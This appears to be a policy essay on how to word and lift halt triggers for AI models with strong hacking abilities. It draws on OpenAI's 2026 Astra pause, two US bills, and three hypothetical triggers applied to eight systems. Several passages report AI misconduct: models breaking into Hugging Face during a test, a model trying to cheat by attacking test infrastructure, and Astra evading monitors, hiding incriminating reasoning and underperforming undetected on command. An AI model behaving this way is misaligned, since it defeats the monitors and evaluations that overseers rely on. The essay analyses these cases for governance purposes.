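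Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. More of the test would need to be public for several states to trust a halt. The text could state the function, the kinds of software, the number of tasks, the testing budget, the pass mark and the rule for uncertain results. The tasks could stay secret until the test is over and the manufacturers have fixed the flaws. Publishing the tasks then would let other governments rerun the test on models they can use.

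The testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task set in advance, a short code that lets anyone check later that nobody swapped the tasks. It would not prove that the tasks were well chosen or that the testers tried hard. To check those things, a sceptical government would want its own experts present, but a developer with an unreleased model, or an agency with a stock of zero-days, may refuse to let them in.

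## Deciding what stops and when it resumes

When a model meets the trigger, its developer has to know what to stop, for how long, and what conditions would allow the stopped work to resume. A drafter should settle this before finishing the definition, because wording that is sensible when the consequence is mild can be far too broad when it is severe.

### How much breadth a consequence can bear

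A Wassenaar listing leads to a separate licence decision for each transfer. Suppose the company behind the spyware on the journalist's laptop wants to sell its operator's console to police forces in three countries. An official considers the buyer and destination of each sale, and might approve two and refuse the third. The company loses one customer, and its engineers keep improving the console.

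Export control has no counterpart to stopping development, and it gives no guidance on when to resume it. A refused exporter can apply again with a different buyer.

A simple calculation shows why the severity of the consequence matters for the definition. Let *p* be the chance that a model covered by the wording is actually dangerous, *H* the harm that the consequence would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of imposing the consequence. Imposing it is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which means that *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*. Here are some invented figures:

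| Consequence | Cost (*C*) | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous (*H*) | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review and extra monitoring | $10 million | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| Halt of one month | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% |

If one in a hundred of the models the wording covers is dangerous, the wording is narrow enough to trigger a review but much too broad to trigger a halt.

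Whether a halt is worthwhile depends heavily on *H*. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, and with $500 billion in the second row, the halt becomes worthwhile at 0.2% as well. People who argue about whether a trigger is too broad may therefore agree about the wording but disagree about the worst case. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the costs and harms. The developer pays for most of a halt, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm, so a developer that writes its own trigger has a reason to write it narrowly.

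### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI came closest to operating a halt trigger when it slowed work on Astra, but two events overlapped. One was a security failure, which the company disclosed in July, in which models running a cyber test without their usual safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was the finding that Astra, which was not involved in that incident, might have reached the Critical threshold.

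| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the incident | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted workloads one by one | The incident |
| For two weeks after the incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra | Mainly the incident |
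| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security controls | The threshold |
| August 18 | Still held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra and cyber workloads | Both |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run, but held back some smaller experimental ones | New safety and security requirements were in place |
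| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. On August 18 it described the pause as part of a general slowdown prompted by both events. On September 1 it gave a more specific explanation, writing that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its infrastructure. According to Axios, OpenAI also told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

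The threshold's own effects are easier to identify in the rules for running models. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After August 7, it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also put Astra and all cyber-related work under its strictest security requirements, including stronger isolation from the internet. According to OpenAI's system card, the company added encryption for saved copies of the model and did not let staff use Astra widely as a coding agent until it had passed alignment tests and completed a period of restricted use.

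The August 7 finding stopped particular activities until they met new rules. The delay to the largest run is harder to attribute. OpenAI held that run back while it set a higher standard for the training environment. The incident had raised concerns about that environment, and Astra's abilities made them more pressing. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold alone would have delayed the run.

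### What the framework required

Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical cyber rating requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this ends the halt once the company has written the standard, even if it has not met it. However, another part of the framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development.

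The April 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards and security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI said then that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published after that revision, had already criticized the company for not working out its response to Critical capabilities. On August 18, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

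OpenAI has a reasonable case that it did what it had promised. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the framework calls for extra safeguards, not a halt, when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach that level. By the time it made the firm finding, it had put stricter controls in place, so it could say that it had met the condition for continuing.

A stricter reader would point out that OpenAI acted on the August finding as though the framework already applied. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But "slow" is weaker than "halt". As of August 18, OpenAI had defined its new security requirements and begun implementing them, and it was continuing some Astra training that met them. On a plain reading, "halt further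 development" covers that training too.

The text can be read either way because it doesn't define "development" or describe a Critical standard. A developer under pressure will choose the more convenient reading, even if it is acting in good faith.

A halt triggered by the formal designation would also have come too late, because OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it designated Astra as Critical.

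### Who decided that work could resume

OpenAI decided what to stop and when to resume. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may do so without the group. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but its announcements don't mention any outsider who had to approve the restart on August 28.

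OpenAI published some evidence for its judgment. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the July incident, giving each model very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

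These results are useful, but they don't settle whether it was safe to resume. In a September 9 revision to Astra's system card, OpenAI noted that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It had also found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol does. OpenAI disclosed at release that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Monitoring was one of the main safeguards the company relied on to continue. A sceptical outside reviewer might have reached the same decision, but would probably have asked for more evidence about the monitoring first.

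A company acting alone also has to consider its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might call for such a pause. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't quite prevent one, because the least careful developer can still affect the others' requirements.

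### A shutdown after an incident

Two bills before Congress would take the decision away from the companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on July 23 by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, relies on incidents. It applies to AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company has at least $500 million a year in revenue from such technology. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after any of these events:

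- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these is a capability, so Astra's skill at breaking into browsers would not have justified an order. The events must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), but that incident began in a test. The government could argue that the models had left the controlled environment by the time they reached another company's systems, and it would probably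 win. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by excluding only events that stay inside the test.

The order must be proportionate. It could require the company to stop running the system, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Training isn't on the list, although shutting down a system might reasonably include its training. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, which makes the order reversible. Officials would check that it had complied, and ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

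The bill has a much better procedure for challenging an order than for ending one. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. No answer within five days counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the bill doesn't state what the company must fix before the secretary should lift an order that was justified when it was issued.

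Few harmless models will sabotage their own shutdown, so the government can attach a drastic consequence to an incident trigger like this without stopping many of them. But the trigger works only after somebody has suffered or narrowly escaped the harm, and a halt trigger is supposed to work earlier.

### A ban on a trait

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, combines two consequences with very different conditions.

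One proposal is a temporary pause on advanced AI development that doesn't depend on any test of a model. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the pause would last until the government had set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had issued safety rules. Everyone could see whether this condition had been met, but meeting it would depend on Congress and a new bureaucracy, so a developer could do nothing to end the pause sooner.

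The other is a ban on superintelligent systems and on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that any one of them is enough to bar people from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system. The six include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, automating or greatly accelerating AI research, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

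As reported, the hacking trait has no qualifiers like OpenAI's "hardened" targets or "many" systems. It resembles the Wassenaar definition before the exemptions, and it carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw the leading models already in use, and quotes the sponsors' statement that today's models can hack into computers in this way. The objection seems right about the hacking trait, since all 19 models that Luo and colleagues tested broke into at least some servers, and defenders use several of the strongest models to repair software.

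Sanders and Casar might accept that result. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office, argues that companies are losing control of systems that could cause mass deaths. A broad wording with a severe consequence is consistent with putting *H* that high. The announcement also criticizes OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for promising to stop or pause under certain conditions without taking meaningful steps to back this up. That is unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused work for weeks, but OpenAI did set the conditions and judge for itself whether it had met them, and it released Astra on the day of the announcement.

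The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports limits on powerful AI, backed the Kill Switch Act but did not endorse the proposed ban, calling for a more measured approach.

The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". If developers could do this, removal would be an excellent condition for lifting a halt. But Anthropic's attempt to hold down the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7 only partly succeeded, and its next models gained the skill anyway. Developers also can't remove only the ability to conduct unauthorized attacks, because a model that can break into a bank's network with the bank's permission can do it without permission.

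### A halt defined by subject

In early December the US government reportedly tried something narrower, according to a New York Times report relayed in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

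Their reply, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

A halt by subject is easy to word, and officials can impose it without measuring any model. It also lets the rest of a general-purpose model's training continue, a great advantage over halting the whole run. But cryptographers study attacks in order to design ciphers that resist them, so pausing the subject stops work on repairs as well as attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a related case in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country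 or a few companies.

A pause of this kind also does little to limit the models' ability. Cryptography rests largely on number theory and other mathematics, so a model that improves at mathematics in general will probably get better at breaking ciphers, even if its developer closes the cryptography project. The pause would limit what people learn from today's models, which is worthwhile if the immediate concern is a leak. The companies' safeguards would apply more directly to what customers can do, but they rely on the same sort of request-sorting that caused trouble for Fable 5.

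The measures differ most in what brings them to an end:

| Measure | What sets it off | What stops | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar listing | Export of a listed item | One transfer | A licence | National export office |
| OpenAI's framework | Critical capability | Further development | Critical standards for safeguards and security | OpenAI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Running the system, or access to it | Not stated, apart from appeals | Homeland Security, then a court |
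| Sanders–Casar pause | Passage of the law | Advanced AI development | A new department and its rules | The federal government |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Any one precursor trait | Development, possession, funding and deployment | Possibly, removal of the trait | The new department |
| Cryptography request | Work on the subject | Research outside a small team | Not public | The companies, since it was a request |

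### Halt or safeguards

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored, and it reported great cost and delay from its security work. These safeguards are expensive but much cheaper than leaving a large training run idle, so a developer can afford to apply them on weaker evidence and to more models.

Safeguards leave the capability in place, though, and the next version will usually have more of it. They also work only while the developer controls the model, since a thief would run it without the monitors and classifiers. A halt limits how capable a stolen model could be. It is the better response when the drafter doubts that any available safeguard would work, and Astra's ability to evade monitors under pressure gives some reason for doubt.

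A drafter can set a different response for each level. Meeting a broad definition could require isolation, monitoring and protection against theft, while meeting a narrower one with a higher pass mark could stop further training. Government orders could also be graduated. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials are to consider measures ranging from slowing a system down to replacing it with an earlier version. The June export directive had no such steps, and Anthropic switched off two models for everyone.

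Safeguards also burden defenders. OpenAI conceded that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Still, vetted defenders can apply for access to a restricted model, which they couldn't do if its developer had never trained it.

### The whole run or some of the work

Stopping particular workloads is less disruptive than stopping a whole run and can target the risk more precisely. In July the danger came from running models in a test, so a rule that halted only training would have let the test continue.

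This creates a problem for any trigger that measures cyber skill, because testers have to run the model with its refusals removed and good tools available, which is when it is most dangerous. They must also keep testing during a halt to learn whether it is safe to resume. So the text should allow testing and safety research to continue, but only in isolated environments. OpenAI sensibly moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first.

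OpenAI's monitoring includes a small halt trigger. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A cautious capability trigger would similarly require proof that the capability is absent. But a false alarm here interrupts only one job, so the alarm can be very sensitive.

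A halt on the whole run must make clear which runs it covers. If it names only the model that the testers examined, the developer can start a new run from an earlier snapshot or carry on with a larger successor. OpenAI's biggest delay concerned future versions of Astra. The halt should therefore cover the tested model, anything trained from its weights, and any other run that the developer expects to match or exceed it. This halt is broad, but an outside inspector could more easily check that a few large runs had stopped than judge whether each of hundreds of workloads met a security rule.

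### Conditions for lifting

A licence applicant can change the deal, but a halted developer usually can't make its model less capable. If developers could resume only when their models no longer met the trigger, most halts would be permanent. A halt could still end if the trigger referred to current defences. Once software makers have patched the flaws that a model finds and it can't find others, it may no longer meet the trigger, even with the same weights.

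The more practical conditions concern the developer. It would have to show that it could protect the model from theft, detect and stop unauthorised actions, and refuse dangerous requests. The text should state each requirement as a testable result. A reader of "New safety and security requirements were in place" learns that OpenAI was satisfied, but not what would have left it unsatisfied. A better condition would be that an outside team with a fixed budget attacks the training environment and neither removes a copy of the weights nor gets a model's code onto the internet.

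If the halt began because a small test couldn't rule the capability out, further testing should be able to end it. The reviewer should have a deadline for deciding whether to lift the halt. The Kill Switch Act treats an official's silence as a refusal, which keeps a possibly dangerous system off but lets the company go to court quickly. The same default would suit a halt on training, provided the reviewer must explain any refusal. Otherwise an agency could keep a training run stopped indefinitely by doing nothing, and a developer would have good reason to contest the original finding of capability.

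## Three draft triggers applied to eight systems

A drafter can test the wording of a trigger, before anyone adopts it, by applying it to systems with known abilities. The three drafts below exist only for this exercise, and no government or company has proposed them.

Draft A copies the function in the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software:

> Training stops if the model can write software that defeats a computer's protective countermeasures and alters a program's execution so that the program runs instructions from outside.

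Draft B adds a level and autonomy, much as OpenAI's Critical threshold does:

> Training stops if the model, without human help, can find unknown flaws in many hardened systems and write working exploits for them.

Draft C makes the conditions cumulative, describes the test and narrows the consequence:

> Training stops on every run without the listed safeguards if the model can, without human help, both write working exploits for unknown flaws in at least a quarter of the hardened systems tested and carry out a whole attack on a hardened network given only a goal. Testers remove the model's refusals, give it the best tools available and allow 48 hours per target. Training also stops if the results leave doubt.

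The 48-hour limit is long enough to include the 41 hours GPT-6 Astra needed to break into a browser. The list of safeguards could follow the controls OpenAI announced for Astra in August: isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encrypted model weights, and monitoring that can interrupt risky activity.

Four of the eight systems are ordinary software. They aren't trained, so no draft could halt them, and we check only whether each tool does what the functional part of the draft describes or writes software that does. The results still matter because wording that covers a debugger will also cover a model that can write one.

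The other four systems are models with published results. Claude Opus 4.8 stands for the ordinary coding model that fixes bugs, Astra for the frontier model at the Critical level, and GPT-5.6-Cyber for the cyber-tuned variant of a weaker model. The modest model is GLM 5.1 from the Chinese company Z.AI, which a security researcher ran inside software he wrote to organise a search for flaws.

| System | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
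|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger | Fits, read literally | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Hot-patching library | Fits, read literally | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Exploit generator used to rank bugs | Usually fits | Fits if it finds the bugs itself | Doesn't fit |
| Spyware delivery platform | Fits if it builds the exploit files | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Ordinary coding model (Claude Opus 4.8) | Halt | Continue | Continue |
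| Frontier general-purpose model (GPT-6 Astra) | Halt | Halt | Halt runs without the safeguards |
| Cyber-tuned variant (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | Halt | Disputable | Depends on one or two test tasks |
| Modest model in strong software (GLM 5.1) | Halt, almost certainly | Continue | Depends on the testers' tools |

### Draft A stops nearly everything

Read literally, Draft A covers a debugger and a hot-patching library, because both locate code that address randomisation has moved and then divert the program's execution. Bratus and colleagues also cite F.L.I.R.T., a technique in the reverse engineering tool IDA Pro that recognises library functions wherever randomisation has put them.

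The Wassenaar list excludes such tools with the phrase "specially designed" and its named exceptions. Draft A has neither, since a model isn't designed for one job and isn't a debugger. Without them, Draft A's definition describes a large part of ordinary systems programming.

Draft A is just as broad when applied to the models. It requires only one full exploit, and Opus 4.8 wrote 22 in 250 attempts on flaws in Firefox. GLM 5.1 would very probably meet it too, since all 19 models in the autonomous penetration experiment broke into at least some servers. Draft A doesn't distinguish a model that can do a security student's homework from Astra, so a developer can't use it to tell when the danger has grown.

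Draft A also misses some attacks. *Ulysses* (2026) describes an exploit generator for web applications that counts an exploit as working only if the expected effect appears on the target. It produced verified exploits for 10 of 25 applications, including the first for four published security advisories. Developers could use it to decide which reported flaws to fix first. Many web exploits defeat no protective countermeasure, so Draft A may cover a debugger but leave out a tool that writes exploits.

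Draft A covers only part of the spyware platform. It covers the program that builds an infected document for the journalist's laptop, because that program produces software that defeats protections. It misses the operator's console and the servers that deliver the document, which don't produce such software, although the Wassenaar states meant to control them.

### Draft B spares most defensive tools

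Draft B doesn't cover a debugger or a hot-patching library, because neither looks for unknown flaws. It also leaves out most commercial penetration testing software, which the export entries can cover, because running exploits that somebody else wrote doesn't count under Draft B. Opus 4.8 is left out too, because in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test the model found flaws in open source programs but never took control of one.

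The exploit generator is harder to place, because "unknown" describes what the software's maker knows, not what the generator does. *Ulysses* works on flaws that someone has already reported, so it falls outside Draft B. The older exploit engines search a program for an exploitable path. When the maker runs such an engine on its own code to rank bugs for repair, an exploit for a newly found bug helps fix it, but an outsider who runs the engine on the same code gets a zero-day. Draft B covers both uses, and the drafter can't exempt the maker's without a test of who the user is.

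Draft B leaves out the spyware platform. This does no harm as long as the platform is ordinary software, since there is no training to stop. But Draft B would also let training continue on a model that was excellent at running such a platform, if the model relied on exploits its user had bought. Such a model could choose targets, write convincing messages and manage hundreds of infected phones.

The result for Astra is a halt. According to OpenAI, Irregular's successful attacks included zero-days in mobile phones and cloud databases, in addition to the browser and operating system that OpenAI's experts tested. One let a user without an account read and change any data in a widely used database service. A developer could still argue about the trigger's words "many" and "hardened", because none of Irregular's attacks succeeded against a fully hardened target.

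GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how much those two words matter. OpenAI used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape V8's own sandbox. The company also reports at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database, and, in an operating system kernel, more than 400 that could give an attacker extra privileges. These four widely used systems might well count as "many."

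On the other side, the V8 attack leaves the intruder inside Chrome's outer sandbox, whereas Astra escaped the sandbox of a browser OpenAI hasn't named and ran commands on the computer. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 400 kernel flaws became working exploits, or how much its researchers contributed. The company rated the model High, below Critical. A reasonable person could reach either answer under Draft B, and the developer would make the choice.

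### Draft C trades one error for another

Draft C covers none of the four ordinary tools. It also excludes the exploit generator, which doesn't plan attacks, and the spyware platform, which doesn't write exploits, so an attacker can get both functions by buying one of each. Nor does it cover a model that supplies only the function an attacker lacks.

Whether Draft C applies to Astra depends on its rule for doubtful results. In Irregular's long attack scenarios, Astra completed 9 of 10 at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has published a complete attack by Astra on a hardened network or shown that it would fail at one, so under Draft C training stops. If Draft C required proof of both abilities, it would not apply to Astra, the one model that OpenAI has rated Critical. OpenAI's threshold avoids this problem because either ability is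 enough to meet it.

The exploit half of Draft C is easier to measure. In Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, the model receives the source code of 22 programs resembling ones in the company's systems and has to break into them. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on 1. The 95% intervals for their true success rates, calculated as before, are about 27% to 65% for Astra and about 1% to 22% for Sol. Sol's whole interval is below the quarter in Draft C, so its training continues whatever happens in the attack half. The test only approximates what the draft describes, because its targets are single programs rather than whole hardened systems.

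OpenAI has published no Sandbox Bench score for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If it solved one task, as Sol did, the test would clear it, but if it solved two, the interval would reach 28% and the test could no longer rule out a solve rate of 25%. So one lucky attempt could decide whether a training run stops. A larger test would settle the matter, but finding a couple of hundred suitable zero-days would be very difficult.

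None of the drafts' wording solves the problem that a general-purpose model has many abilities besides hacking, but Draft C's narrower consequence helps. Draft B would stop Astra's progress in medicine and programming along with its progress in hacking. Draft C would let work continue wherever the safeguards are in place, which is close to what OpenAI did in August when it paused only the Astra activities that didn't meet its stricter controls.

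But under Draft C, a developer that has installed the safeguards can train a much more capable successor without ever stopping, because the draft doesn't limit the ability itself. A fixed list of safeguards can also become inadequate as models improve. Monitoring is on the list, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. Someone who thinks no available safeguard would work has reason to prefer the consequence in Draft B.

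### The software around a modest model

Drafts A and B don't specify how to test the model, which leaves a developer room to argue about the word "can". OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a demonstration exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to check that a repair works. Standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers a version scanner instead. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and runs it, so a test with refusals in place would reflect the customer's status rather than the model's capability.

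The tools that testers give a model can matter just as much. Niels Provos, a security researcher, built a framework called IronCurtain in which one instance of a model directs others and keeps a journal of what they have tried, without reading the target's code itself. The others guess at a flaw, then write a small program to check it. Provos reports in APNIC Blog's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that he ran the search with Anthropic's models, then replaced them with GLM 5.1 without changing the framework. GLM 5.1 found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years and produced an input that confirmed it. Its runs averaged about 27 million tokens and cost roughly $30 each.

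Under Draft B, this model's training continues, because a confirmed flaw isn't a working exploit. Provos used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to work out how severe the flaw was. The framework couldn't make up for every weakness in a model, since a smaller one he tried couldn't run the workflow at all.

*ChainAgent* (2026) compared agents on web applications written in PHP. The small model DeepSeek-v4-Flash found 136 real vulnerabilities when run in a purpose-built agent and 58 when run in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Even with a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, Codex still lagged behind the purpose-built agent in working out how flaws combine into an attack, finding only 13% of the components from which an attacker could reach their goal. A developer who tested a model only in Codex would underestimate what it could do in better software.

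AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, gives the software the most credit. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tested, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. However, the models were given only the relevant piece of code. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the result doesn't mean that someone could get the same findings by running a cheap model on a large codebase, and AISLE's researchers accept that writing a working exploit might take a model as strong as Mythos. The *Ulysses* results fit this caution, since the tool exploited 4 applications when it had to locate the flaw and 10 when its users supplied the location.

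Draft C partly solves the problem by requiring the best tools available. A model that looks harmless in an ordinary coding agent might fail Draft C inside a framework like IronCurtain, even if it passed a carelessly run test for Draft B. But Draft C can't require tools that nobody has written yet. GLM 5.1's weights are already public, and anyone can improve the software around them without training anything, so no halt can prevent these improvements. A drafter can only allow for them while a model is still in training, by setting the pass mark lower than today's tools would justify.

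### Subtracting repair from attack

Astra is also one of the better models at repairing code, and Drafts B and C give it no credit for that. An obvious change would be to halt only models that favour attackers. Let *E* be the share of exploit tasks a model completes, *R* the share of repair tasks, and *m* a margin. Training stops if *E* − *R* is greater than *m*. Here are some invented results with a margin of 20 points:

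| Model | Exploit score | Repair score | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker | 60% | 30% | 30 | Halt |
| The same model after training on repair | 65% | 50% | 15 | Continue |
| Weak model that can't repair anything | 25% | 0% | 25 | Halt |
| Very strong at both | 95% | 90% | 5 | Continue |

A developer can move from the first row to the second by training the model to fix bugs, which is a legitimate thing to do. A model has to understand a flaw to repair it, so its exploit score may well rise too, and the developer would then have a more dangerous model after the halt than before it. The weak model in the third row has to stop, although almost any criminal could find a better one. The same would apply to a small model that a company trained to test defences but never taught to write patches.

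Real scores give equally odd results. Astra exploited 39.0% of the recent V8 flaws and passed 64.2% of its attempts at repair on CWE-bench, so its exploit score minus its repair score is −25. These tests aren't comparable, and the drafter would have to choose an attack test and a repair test of equal difficulty, though nobody knows what equal difficulty means here. BountyBench used the same flaws for both, and there OpenAI's o3 had a difference of −42.5 in the company's own coding software and +2.5 in a plainer agent. A developer could therefore move the result by 45 points by changing the software around the model, without training it.

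Some training changes a model's scores more than its skills. OpenAI trained its first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, which made it more willing to attack but about as capable as before. Training a model to refuse more would lower *E*. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. If the repair test gives marks for the report, a developer could raise *R* by training the model to write longer ones. A model might also hold back on the exploit tasks, and OpenAI found that Astra could do so undetected when told to. That is a risk for any trigger based on a score, but a developer could avoid this one without cheating.

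The margin can also stay the same while both scores rise. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 39.5% of ExploitGym tasks, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also calls the model its strongest yet for finding flaws and helping to patch them, but gives no score for patching alone. If the repair score also rose by about 13.5 points, the margin would not change and the trigger would not detect the progress.

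Requiring a model to exceed both a minimum exploit score and the margin would avoid halting the weak model in the table, but developers could still evade a halt through repair training. If exceeding either one triggered a halt, the minimum would produce all the useful halts, and the margin would only add halts for weak models.

The margin is based on the idea that a model's skill at repair makes up for its skill at attack, which is doubtful even with perfect tests. A patch protects people only once somebody has reviewed, accepted and installed it. OpenAI wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to patching them. In the five-day sprint that opened its programme for open source projects, participants found hundreds of issues for review and merged dozens of patches. OpenAI also cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open source projects. In 94%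 of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. An attacker can use any flaw those developers haven't got to yet, however well the model could have fixed it.
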